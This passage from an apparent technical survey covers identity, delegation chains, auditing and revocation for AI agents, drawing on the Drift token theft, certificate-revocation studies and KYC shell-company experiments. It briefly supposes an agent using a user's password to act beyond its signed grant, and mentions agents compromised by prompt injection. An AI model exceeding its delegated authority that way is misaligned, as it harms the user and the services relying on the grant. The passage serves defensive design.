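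The thieves had valid tokens for an application the customers had approved, so they did not have to break into Salesforce or guess a customer's password. They also searched the copied records for other credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud services. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the copied data and replaced them, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the copying began.

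Narrower permissions would probably have reduced the loss, since a website chat tool has little need to copy years of support records in bulk. Proof of possession might have offered only limited protection, because intruders inside Drift's cloud environment might have been able to take the private keys too, or use them there.

In Ana's chain, the booking agent would be the attractive target because it works for so many people. If it held 10,000 unspent grants capped at $450 each, a thief who got the grants and the agent's key could spend up to $4.5 million. If the payment service kept a running total, the thief could spend no more than $450 for any one customer. There would be fewer grants to steal if they expired within an hour.

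### What a stranger could verify

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with a signed credential. It would include the agent's identity and properties, the permissions Ana had granted, and information about Ana. An airline could use it to verify that the caller is an AI agent acting for a specific person with that person's permission.

The credential could also describe what the agent cannot do. In one example, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials and gives a diagnosis without being able to watch a video in the patient's file. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

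The link to "a specific person" may be weaker than it sounds, because South and colleagues accept an email account as one way to make it. In that case, the airline would learn only that the agent acts for whoever controls the account. They also want software to translate instructions in ordinary language into precise rules, which could also introduce errors. If Ana asks for "a cheap flight" and the software turns this into "any flight under $500", the airline will correctly check a rule that doesn't match what Ana meant.

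Standards groups have many drafts for agents but no finished system. *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users*, a draft cited in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, lets a user approve an agent by name and issues a token that identifies both of them. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a standard way to describe and check delegation chains. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reported in October that the IETF's OAuth group was examining whether some of its long-standing assumptions still held, partly because software now acts with less direct human involvement.

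In April, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed AIMS, a draft submitted to the WIMSE group that combines existing standards into an architecture for agents. AIMS covered more of an agent's life cycle than other proposals, but its security sections were unfinished. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) warns against merging claims about the user, the agent and the delegation into one token or label, because the result can imply more authority than the recipient can verify.

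| Proposal | What the airline could verify | What it would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Credential from South and colleagues | That an AI agent is acting for an identified person with stated permissions | Whoever vouched for the person and described the agent |
| *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users* | That Ana approved the travel agent | The server that issued the token, and every later handover |
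| Zhou's certificates | That no agent has more authority than its parent, and that the agent's tools match its certificate | The organisations at the top of the chain, and the agent's choices |
| A system that met Reece's requirements | That authority only shrank, that Ana was the principal throughout, and that the caller holds the right key | That the first key belongs to the company it names, and the agent's choices |

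No protocol can remove the need to trust the first key. Reece separates obtaining an unknown company's key, which software can do automatically, from establishing that the key belongs to the real company. Someone has to establish that once. Afterwards, the company can sign each new key with its old one, so the airline does not have to repeat the check.

All of this also assumes that the agent can reach the airline only through the signed grant. If Ana has also given the travel agent her password, a valid chain proves what the agent presented, but not that it stayed within the chain's limits. For example, the agent could present a valid $430 grant to one service and log in as Ana at another.

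For ordinary tickets, the airline may not need a verifiable chain of authority. Airlines have long sold through human travel agencies without checking what each traveller authorized. The agencies are accredited and settle their accounts, and a traveller with the wrong ticket can complain to the agency. If the booking agent's operator paid from its own account and accepted the cost of disputed tickets, the airline would only need to recognise that operator, and a signed request would mostly be enough for that. A chain is more valuable when the last agent is unknown, its operator has little money, or the agent acts directly on the customer's account.

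### Reconstructing the chain afterwards

When something goes wrong, each company knows only its own part of what happened. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a case much like Ana's. A user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through the agents of a booking agency and an airline, and the user gets a business-class ticket that he cannot cancel. He cannot tell whose agent made the mistake.

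Under their design, every party records its own part, and a shared identifier travels with the request so that an investigator can put the records together. They propose four kinds of record:

- *interaction records*, of what the user asked for and approved;
- *delegation records*, of who passed which authority to whom;
- *authorization transition records*, of each change in an agent's permissions;
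- *action records*, of what an agent did, made where the action took effect.

The records would go to an auditing service separate from the agents. *Attestation* would provide evidence of what software was running when a record was made. A public log like those for web certificates would show when a record existed and that nobody had changed it since. The log could keep the text of a conversation private by storing only a fingerprint of it, but the records as a whole can still reveal a good deal about users.

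The design does not deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the operators. It also does not prevent a bad purchase, because it is meant to be used afterward.

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group on tracing how agents delegate and interact (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati objected that there seemed to be "quite a lot of overlap" with WIMSE, OAuth and other work. The request itself listed six overlapping groups. The IETF declined it on 6 July without giving a reason in the request's public history.

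AUDIT got a session at the IETF meeting in San Francisco in November. The agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of AUDIT's scope and charter and ruled out presentations of particular solutions.

The design overlaps with existing standards because it relies on OAuth, WIMSE and earlier work on attestation and public logs. But those standards do not by themselves link what Ana asked for to what the airline sold, and she needs that link to get a refund. The link may survive even if one company is dishonest. If the booking agency deleted its records, the travel agent's record could still show an instruction to buy a cheap economy ticket, and the airline's could show an order for business class. If the travel agent could also prove that the agency received its instruction, the change must have happened at the agency.

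## Cancelling a compromised or misused identity

Suppose a thief copies the private key that ShopHelper's agents use to sign their requests. The company can stop using the key as soon as it finds out, but the thief can still use his copy to make signatures that pass verification. Each website will accept them until it learns that the key is void. To cancel a credential, the company has to tell everyone who might accept it, including websites it has never dealt with. Web certificates have the same problem, and researchers have measured how well the attempts to solve it worked.

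### Revocation lists and online checks

The first attempt was the *certificate revocation list* (CRL). Each certificate authority (CA) publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has cancelled, and each certificate contains the address of that list. A browser is supposed to download the list before it trusts the certificate. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found that half of all certificates pointed to a list of 51 KB or more, and that the largest list, Apple's, was 76 MB.

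With the *Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP), the browser asks the CA about one certificate instead of checking the list. The CA returns a short signed answer, which typically stays valid for a few days. If no answer arrives, the browser either rejects the certificate (*hard-fail*) or accepts it (*soft-fail*).

Nearly all browsers adopted soft-fail. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, gives the reasons. Hotel networks often block every outside server until the guest logs in, and the login page may have a certificate that the browser needs to check. CAs' servers sometimes go down. And if browsers required an answer, an attacker could take thousands of websites offline by flooding a single CA's servers.

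But soft-fail gives little protection against an attacker with a stolen certificate. To use the certificate against someone's browser, the attacker has to intercept that person's traffic, and can then usually block the browser's revocation check with the CA too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. An attacker who cannot block the check can attach an old CA response that predates the revocation but may still be valid.

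Online checks also slowed pages by a median of about 300 milliseconds in 2012, and they revealed to the CA which internet address was visiting which website. Fox-IT could estimate the number of DigiNotar's victims only because of this leak.

### What website owners did after Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many web servers. An attacker could use it to read up to 64 KB of a server's memory at a time, which might include the private key. OpenSSL kept no log of such requests, so the owner of an affected server had to assume that somebody had the key. The proper response was to fix the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

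Outsiders normally can't tell when a website ought to revoke a certificate, but they could after the Heartbleed bug. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues scanned the whole IPv4 internet roughly weekly and picked out the certificates of the million most popular sites. They tested which servers still had the bug and inferred from the other servers' responses which of those used to have it.

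They found 107,712 exposed certificates that had not expired by 30 April, 23 days after the announcement. By then, owners had replaced 26.7% of them and revoked fewer than 13%.

An exposed key was not necessarily stolen, and some owners may have thought the risk was small. But even owners who replaced their certificates, apparently because of Heartbleed, revoked only 40% of the 36,781 old ones. A thief with the key to any of the rest could have continued to impersonate the site. Some of the unrevoked certificates were not due to expire until 2020. In 912 cases the owner reused the old key in the new certificate, so the replacement gave no protection against a thief who had that key.

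When the researchers downloaded the CAs' lists, 95% were less than a day old, so the lists were not the main cause of the delay. The number of revocations also dropped every weekend, which suggests that the delay came from people, either at the websites or at the CAs.

### Which browsers checked

Revoking a certificate achieves nothing if browsers don't check whether it has been revoked. To test whether they do, Liu's team created their own CA, made the browsers trust it, and set up 244 test sites with different kinds of certificates. Some certificates were revoked, and some had a status server that didn't respond. The team visited the sites with 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The table shows the results for ordinary certificates. Some browsers checked the more expensive EV certificates more thoroughly.

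| Browser in 2015 | What it checked | If it got no answer about the site's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 | Nothing on Mac or Linux; at most one of the CA's certificates on Windows | Accepted it |
| Firefox 40 | The site's own certificate, by OCSP only | Accepted it |
| Safari 6 to 8, Opera 31 | The site's certificate and the CA's | Usually accepted it |
| Internet Explorer 11 | The site's certificate and the CA's | Rejected it |
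| Safari, Chrome and Internet Explorer on phones | Nothing | Accepted it |

Liu and colleagues, who could not test Firefox on Android, write that website owners see no reason to revoke certificates because browsers rarely check for revocation, and browser makers see no reason to check because owners rarely revoke. Signing and checking internet routes had a similar problem.

Chrome had mostly stopped checking revocations with CAs by then. Google instead collected some revocations into a short list, called a CRLSet, and sent it to every copy of Chrome as an update. To defeat this method, an attacker has to block the victim's updates continuously from the day of the revocation, rather than block a single check at the moment of attack. But CRLSets covered few revocations. Of the 11.5 million revoked certificates that Liu's team found, only 0.35% were ever in a CRLSet. Google had hoped to send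 only the revocations that mattered for security, but CAs seldom recorded a useful reason for revoking a certificate.

### Complete lists and shorter lifetimes

Firefox now receives the complete list of revoked certificates in compressed form, through a system described in Mozilla's *CRLite*. The system uses filters, compact tables that never miss a revoked certificate but sometimes flag a valid one. Because the transparency logs show which certificates exist, Mozilla can work out in advance which valid ones the first filter would flag and add a second filter to clear them. Firefox looks up each certificate on the user's computer, so the lookup doesn't reveal which site the user is visiting.

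The revocation lists published by certificate authorities (CAs) total 300 MB. CRLite, Firefox's compressed version, downloads about 300 KB a day and updates every 12 hours. By Mozilla's count, Chrome's equivalent, CRLSets, is twice as large and contains about 1% of revocations. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in 2025, starting with Firefox 137, and has since prepared a release for Android. In March 2025 it also changed its rules to press CAs to revoke certificates on time and prepare for mass revocations, according to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking*.

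OCSP is meanwhile disappearing. Let's Encrypt, a large CA that issues free certificates, turned its service off on 6 August 2025. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since a government could compel a CA to record who visits which site. The service handled up to 340 billion requests a month that year. Google's CA postponed shutting down its own OCSP service until May 2026 because some customers depended on it (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

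The other response is to make certificates expire sooner, so that less depends on revocation. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, published a plan to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. The dates below come from Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
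| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Let's Encrypt plans to go slightly further, as de Wet reports in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*.

A short certificate lifetime helps even if nobody notices that the key was stolen, but only if the owner makes a new key at each renewal. Certificates are public, so if the new one contains the old key, the thief can use it too. Zhang and colleagues found that at times up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key. An agent scheme that relies on short lifetimes should require a new key at each renewal.

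### How long a stolen key keeps working

The time for which a thief can use a stolen credential, the *exposure window*, has three parts:

W = D + R + S

D is how long the owner takes to detect the theft, R is how long the owner or issuer takes to withdraw the credential, and S is how long old copies of the key or its status stay valid elsewhere. If the credential expires first, the window closes then.

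For Web Bot Auth, S depends on how long websites store a copy of the operator's key directory. Meunier and Major write that their draft "defines no revocation". The operator can only delete the key from its directory, and each website keeps accepting the key until it fetches a new copy. The draft's example directory sets this storage time to one day.

Suppose ShopHelper's operator takes two days to notice that a key has been stolen, and the thief acts once per second. Suppose also that the operator needs an hour to delete a key from its own directory, or six hours to get a CA to list a certificate as revoked. For certificates that nobody checks for revocation, assume the thief steals the key on the certificate's first day.

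| Stolen credential | D | R | S | Window | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth key, stored by sites for a day | 48 h | 1 h | 24 h | 73 h | 262,800 |
| Web certificate, checked with CRLite | 48 h | 6 h | 12 h | 66 h | 237,600 |
| Web certificate, with an OCSP answer valid for four days | 48 h | 6 h | 96 h | 150 h | 540,000 |
| 47-day web certificate, never checked | – | – | – | 1,128 h | 4.1 million |
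| 200-day web certificate, never checked | – | – | – | 4,800 h | 17.3 million |

A person who acted once a minute without sleeping would manage 4,380 actions in 73 hours. But thieves with ordinary scripts have long been able to work at machine speed, so such large numbers of actions are not unique to agents. An agent adds the ability to do varied work at that speed, such as writing a plausible message to each of a company's customers.

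Detection takes up 48 of the 73 hours, and even that may be optimistic. In the Drift theft, twelve days passed between the first copying and the cancellation of the tokens. Storing the directory for five minutes instead of a day would cut the window in the first row only to about 49 hours. But if an automatic alarm detected the theft in ten minutes and the operator deleted the key in another five, the same change would cut the window from just over 24 hours to 20 minutes, or from 87,300 actions to 1,200.

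The extra traffic should be manageable. If 100,000 websites fetched the directory every five minutes, the operator would answer about 333 requests per second, while Let's Encrypt's status service handled more than 140,000. The privacy problem with OCSP is also much smaller here, because the operator runs the directory itself and already knows which sites its agents visit.

The seat-belt objection is weaker for agents too. A thief who impersonates a website has to sit between the visitor and the site, where he can usually block the check. A thief with ShopHelper's key can connect to a shop from anywhere, but he has no control over the shop's connection to the key directory. ImperialViolet makes the same exception for signed programs that arrive by email, where even soft-fail checks make an attack much harder.

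The thief could still try to knock the directory offline. Under the draft, sites must not delete a stored key when a fetch fails, because otherwise an operator's outage would cancel its keys everywhere. The draft does not limit how long a site may rely on an old copy during an outage, so sites should set their own limit and treat requests as unverified after that.

Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster than deleting the key. But short lifetimes restrict only someone who has copied a signature, since a thief with the key can make new ones. Some sites will also check one signature and then issue a session token for later requests. Those sites have to end the thief's sessions separately, or he can keep using them after the key is deleted.

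### Cancelling authority that an agent has passed on

Ana gave her travel agent authority to spend $500, and it issued a booking agent a separate credential to spend $450 of that. If Ana cancels her trip and withdraws the first grant, the booking agent's credential does not change. An airline that checks only signatures and expiry dates will still find the chain of credentials valid.

Web certificates have a simpler version of this problem, because a site's certificate depends on the CA's intermediate certificate. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) points out that checking a chain of *n* certificates against revocation lists takes *n* connections, and that an OCSP response covers only one certificate. In 2015, Firefox dealt with this by checking only the last certificate for ordinary sites. Doing the same for agents would mean checking only the booking agent's credential and missing Ana's cancellation.

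The airline could check the status of every link before each sale. If a chain had four links and each status server worked 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, about 0.4% of sales would fail under hard-fail (1 − 0.999⁴). That failure rate is tolerable for flights but probably not for an agent that makes thousands of small requests. The booking agent could instead collect a recent signed statement about each link and attach them all to its order. Websites can do this with OCSP answers, which is called *stapling*, but in 2015 only about 3% of certificates came from servers that supported it.

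Short-lived credentials expire without anyone having to check whether they have been revoked, but no credential should be allowed to outlast the one it was issued from. Suppose each credential lasts an hour and Ana withdraws her grant just after the travel agent receives its credential. Without that rule, the travel agent could issue a new one-hour credential to the booking agent at minute 59, and the booking agent could do the same for a third agent just before its own expired. Ana's authority would survive for nearly three hours, and longer in a longer chain. With the rule, all the credentials would expire within the first hour.

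Ana could also send the cancellation down the chain, but that works only if every agent has recorded whom it delegated to, and a hijacked agent may leave out the sub-agent she needs to stop. For payments, she would do better to cancel through the payment service that holds her card. Once she tells it to stop, no agent can spend her money through it, whatever credentials the agent holds. She would still have to ask for a refund on anything the agents had already bought.

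### Banned operators that come back

Cancelling a name has little effect on an operator that can take another, and Web Bot Auth does not try to prevent operators from doing so. The operator may not need to buy a new domain, because each subdomain can have its own key directory and counts as a separate identifier. To make a ban last longer than a few minutes, a site should apply it to the whole registered domain.

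Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the general problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people from a large population meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can freely take a new name. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have built up a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that when people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better. Treating newcomers poorly is wasteful because many of them are honest, but without it cheats would return under new names.

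If an operator gains G from abuse before each ban, and a new name costs c in fees and d in dues, such as a deposit or a month limited to small orders, returning under a new name is profitable whenever G > c + d. For example, if an operator can make $200 from scraping or fraud before a shop notices, and a domain costs $10, the dues have to be worth at least $190 to stop it. An honest operator bears the dues only once, while a cheat bears them again after every ban.

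Web Bot Auth is a harder case than the model because the draft gives websites no way to share their assessments of an agent. An operator that one website has banned can use the same name on another. Shared lists such as Cloudflare's fill this gap, but they also make it harder for small new operators to get started.

Friedman and Resnick considered two alternatives to dues. The first, an entry fee, would let people trust newcomers but shut out those who couldn't afford it. In the second, an issuer would give each person one free name that she can never replace, using cryptography so that the issuer cannot tell which name she received. For agents, this would make a ban last, though people could still sell or lend their names. It would also be harsh on someone whose agent was compromised by a prompt injection, since she could not start again. Bans on irreplaceable names should therefore expire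 or allow an appeal.

### Who should be able to cancel

A single authority able to cancel an agent's identity everywhere would close many of these gaps, but if websites refused every agent whose status they could not confirm, an outage at the authority would stop honest agents across the web. An attacker who broke into the authority could do the same on purpose. Short credential lifetimes carry a similar risk, because an issuer can cut off an agent by failing to renew its credential. A site that renews a 47-day certificate two-thirds of the way through its lifetime can survive an outage of about 16 days at its CA, but an agent that renews a one-hour credential at the same point can survive only 20 minutes.

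An authority may also hesitate to revoke a credential that many others depend on. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* deals mainly with CAs that are "too big to be revoked", because revoking their certificates would cut off too many websites. In 2020 Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke about three million certificates because of a bug in its checks, but it revoked only 1.7 million at first, to avoid breaking sites that had not yet replaced theirs. A platform that ran millions of agents under one credential would be similarly protected from revocation.

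Deliberate abuse is harder to document. Comodo's revocation of Ian Carroll's accurate "Stripe, Inc" certificate is one of the clearer cases, and it did little damage. But browsers ignored most revocations for years, so the power to revoke was seldom worth abusing. If a cancellation took effect everywhere within minutes, a government would have much more reason to use it to silence a news service's agent, as would a company trying to obstruct a rival's agent.

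The record therefore supports dividing the power to revoke. Operators should be able to cancel their own keys, users the permissions they have granted, and websites an agent's access to their site, all immediately and without anyone's approval. A registry that can cut an agent off from many sites at once needs more restraint, because its mistakes spread just as quickly. Revocation lists already allow a temporary "hold" on a certificate. An agent registry could likewise suspend an agent within minutes during an attack, with the suspension ending automatically after a day or two unless the registry published its reasons for making it permanent.

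## Checking who the customer is: financial KYC

A banned operator can return under a new name partly because nobody made it prove who it was the first time. Banks have been legally required to check their customers' identities for decades, under rules called *know your customer* (KYC). Checking signatures and routes is mostly voluntary, so banks are the best guide to what happens when the law makes businesses identify their customers.

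### What a bank has to do

The rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards. If ShopHelper's company applies for an account, the bank has to do five things, and each has a weak point.

| Step | What the bank does | How a criminal gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Asks for the company's name, address and registration, and who will run the account | Invents a person, for instance by joining a real identity number to a false name |
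| Verify | Compares the answers with passports and official records | Supplies forged or stolen documents |
| Find the owner | Looks for the *beneficial owner*, the person who really owns or controls the company | Uses a company whose owner nobody recorded, or pays a stand-in |
| Monitor | Compares payments with what the customer said it would do | Spreads payments across several banks, none of which sees the whole |
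| Report | Tells the authorities about suspicious activity, but not the customer | Moves the money before anyone reads the report |

A US rule that took effect in 2018 required banks to look for anyone who owned at least 25% of a company, plus one person who controlled it. Banks may have to calculate indirect ownership. If a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of ShopHelper, her indirect share is 30%. If five partners each own 20%, none of them meets the ownership threshold.

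Biometric Update's *AI-generated fraud accelerates push for cryptographic organizational identity* reports that generative AI now helps people produce false documents and company records in bulk. But a criminal may not need to forge anything, because he can buy the login to an account that someone else, such as a student, opened honestly. The student's name, passport and address are all genuine, so the first three checks succeed and only monitoring can reveal that somebody else is moving the money.

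A *shell company* has no real business but can own property and hold a bank account. Most are legal and harmless, but they are also useful for hiding money. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) illustrates this with a review of 213 cases of large-scale corruption. In 150 of them, the culprits had used shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

### Asking 3,773 firms for an anonymous company

FATF's rules require that the authorities be able to find a shell company's real owner. In practice this depended on *corporate service providers*, the firms that set up and sell companies, because most government registries did not collect the information. *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether these firms asked customers for identification.

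The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company to reduce taxes, limit liability and keep his business confidential. Almost all the emails asked which identity documents the provider would need. Two people independently classified every answer:

- *compliant*, if the provider wanted a certified copy of a government photo ID;
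- *partially compliant*, if it wanted some identification but not a certified copy;
- *non-compliant*, if it would sell the company without any identification.

Providers did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and asked for none at all in 22%. These percentages are of all replies, including refusals. When providers offered a company, they required no identification about 30% of the time.

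The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would have to approach to get an untraceable company. In the international sample, 8.4% of all emails produced an offer of one, so the count was 12 (1 ÷ 0.084), few enough for a criminal to contact in an afternoon.

Each provider received a randomly chosen version of the email, so differences in the answers can be attributed to the wording. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version, he worked in government procurement and came from a country such as Uzbekistan. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. The table shows the main results, excluding the separate US sample.

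| Version of the email | Emails | Wanted no ID | Wanted certified ID | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Mentions FATF's rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Mentions penalties too | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

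Reminding providers of the rule did not make them follow it. The obvious corruption risk barely changed the share willing to sell without identification. Providers were warier of the possible terrorist, but they showed it mainly by not answering, and a smaller share asked him for certified documents.

Findley and colleagues write that demand for certified documents "fell precipitously" when the customer offered extra money, from 18.9% to 14.2%. The share of providers that asked for no identification also fell. The offer made providers less strict about the kind of document, but there is no sign that it persuaded more of them to ask for none.

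The researchers later sent a harmless question to the providers that had never answered. Very few replied to that either, so caution does not explain most of the silence.

In the US sample of 1,722 providers, only 10 replies asked for certified identification. One version of the email falsely claimed that the US tax authority enforced the identification rules. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that 7.6% of American providers offered a company without identification when the email included this claim, compared with 11.1% when it didn't. The prospect of enforcement by an agency they feared seems to have influenced providers more than the rules alone.

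### Rich countries and tax havens

The most surprising result was that providers in tax havens followed the rules much better than those in rich countries. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed 1,639 of the providers, in 176 countries. These are the answers to the basic email:

| Provider's location | Wanted no ID | Wanted certified ID | Refused | Did not reply |
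|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries, mostly rich | 13.7% | 14.1% | 12.3% | 44.7% |
| Tax havens | 4.0% | 39.8% | 5.7% | 34.8% |
| Developing countries | 8.0% | 9.9% | 12.9% | 51.1% |

Rich countries had pressed tax havens to tighten their rules, and a small economy that depends on selling companies could lose a lot if FATF blacklists it. Several countries that license and inspect providers had near-perfect records in the experiment, while the United States did not license them. The results therefore support compulsory identification, provided that somebody inspects the providers who check customers' identities.

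FATF graded countries mainly on whether they had suitable laws, and the grades were a poor guide to what providers did. Allred and colleagues found that a country's grade on beneficial ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in its providers' behavior.

The researchers found most providers for the experiment through internet searches, which would miss firms that avoid publicity and may be laxer. They also stopped before buying anything, so a provider might have asked for documents later. That seems unlikely, because Sharman had previously pursued 45 such firms to the final step and none changed its requirements.

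*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round, run in 2020 and 2021, that found no improvement. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification was 10%, up from 8.7% a decade earlier. Requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, although refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The list of providers had changed, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real. But the rules that countries added over those ten years had no visible benefit.

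### Whether banks do better

Banks are larger than these firms and face far heavier penalties. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies for *Banking bad?* and emailed banks to ask for corporate accounts. Some companies came from places associated with corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous. The researchers also varied the stated revenue, from $500,000 to $30 million, to see whether banks would accept more risk for a more valuable customer.

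The summary of *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* describes more than 15,000 emails sent to 5,000 banks. Banks responded only slightly to risk, and revenue made no difference. The researchers think banks follow fixed routines rather than weighing up each customer. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) adds that banks seemed to accept or reject new customers outright rather than investigate them.

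This is weaker evidence than the shell company study. *Behavioral Institutionalism*, a 2021 draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that about 75% of banks ignored even a harmless preliminary email, so the results describe an unusually responsive minority. A bank may also investigate only after a customer has submitted a full application. Still, the draft cites a survey in which Britain's financial regulator found that more than half of banks had failed to make the required extra checks on risky customers, with some explaining that the customer was "very nice".

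Banks, like the phone companies that signed fraudulent calls, have a commercial reason to be lax. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied American banks that received a windfall from shale gas drilling in other states, and so presumably had less need to compete for new deposits. Those banks filed fewer reports of suspicious activity. Gao and colleagues conclude that criminals go to lax banks, which then have more suspicious activity to report. High numbers of reports also predicted later violations. A regulator who treated the number of reports as a measure of diligence would therefore be misled.

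### What the system costs and catches

The UN drug office's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) puts criminal proceeds in 2009 at about $2.1 trillion, of which $1.6 trillion was available for laundering. It estimates that authorities seized or froze "much less than 1%" of that $1.6 trillion, probably around 0.2%, which would be about $3.2 billion.

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), estimates that the authorities intercept $3 billion of $3 trillion a year, or 0.1%. Businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance by the same estimate, which is more than $100 for each dollar intercepted. Another estimate, cited in ECAEF's *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing*, puts compliance costs at $213.9 billion in 2020 and $274.1 billion in 2022.

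None of these figures is precise. UNODC's range for criminal income is 2.3% to 5.5% of the world economy, and Pol describes the data as poorly validated in the paper's abstract. Compliance budgets probably also pay for some fraud prevention that banks would want anyway. But even if the true share of criminal money seized were five times Pol's estimate, it would be only 0.5%.

The more serious objection is that seizures don't measure how much crime KYC prevents or helps solve. If KYC deterred 5% of profitable crime, that would be about $105 billion a year on UNODC's figures, and none of it would appear in the seizure statistics. Bank records also help the police identify suspects and prove cases, whether or not anyone recovers the money. Findley and colleagues make a related objection, that seizure totals give little idea of how many violations go unnoticed.

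These benefits are plausible, but the reply contains no measurements of them. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) accept that effectiveness is hard to measure but conclude that the system is expensive and "seems far from effective". The shell company experiment is also evidence against strong deterrence, at least for people organised enough to send a dozen emails. KYC probably works best against careless criminals and for tracing people who had no reason to hide.

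### Registers of owners and the American retreat

A government can require companies to report their real owners to a central register instead of relying on each bank. Britain opened one to the public, but for years nobody checked the entries. According to Findley and colleagues, one entry listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Britain began making company directors and owners verify their identities only in November 2025.

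The United States instead dropped most of its ownership reporting requirements. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required tens of millions of companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, and reporting began in 2024. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners. The exemption removed a source that banks and police might have used to check a customer's answers, in a country whose providers had done especially badly in the experiment.

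Supporters of the change saw the reports as a burden on millions of honest small businesses. Unverified reports would also have caught few liars, but a false report can be evidence of an offence, much as a false A-level attestation can be evidence against a phone company.

### Customers that banks turn away

Penalties for accepting criminal customers can lead banks to refuse honest ones. Suppose a small money transfer business would earn a bank $200 a year, and the bank sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that the account will lead to a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500, so the bank would expect to lose money on the account even though almost every such business is honest. A closer investigation might reduce the risk but could easily cost more than $200.

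Banks call this *de-risking*. It has affected whole countries, because large banks closed the accounts that smaller foreign banks used for international payments. *Blame Game*, a scholarly chapter, points out that earlier complaints that the rules were unfair or ineffective had achieved little. Regulators began to reconsider only after banks started closing these accounts, so the closures also gave banks leverage.

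Governments can exploit the same caution. Anthony (2025), of the libertarian Cato Institute, describes Operation Choke Point, in which the US Department of Justice used banks between 2013 and 2017 to pressure both criminals and payday lenders, whose business was legal but unpopular. In August 2025, President Trump issued a "fair banking" order in response to complaints about account closures. Cato has long opposed financial regulation, but the risk it describes is real, because officials can exclude a lawful business without proving anything in court.

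Agents could face the same treatment. If a website or payment company had to pay for the harm done by any agent it admitted, it would prefer agents from a few well-known operators. It might reject a student's open-source agent, or one from a country with poor records, without assessing it.

### Know your agent

*Know your agent* (KYA) schemes take their name from KYC, in which a bank checks who its customer is. Instead, they mostly check which agent is calling and what its user has permitted.

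*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, recommends three steps before an agent does anything important. The service should check the operator's signature, check that the user's permission covers this exact action, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the user. It should then send the user a receipt. Loosemore expects many agents to work through the user's own browser and show no credentials. The service's limits would still protect it from those agents, which makes them the most useful part of the proposal.

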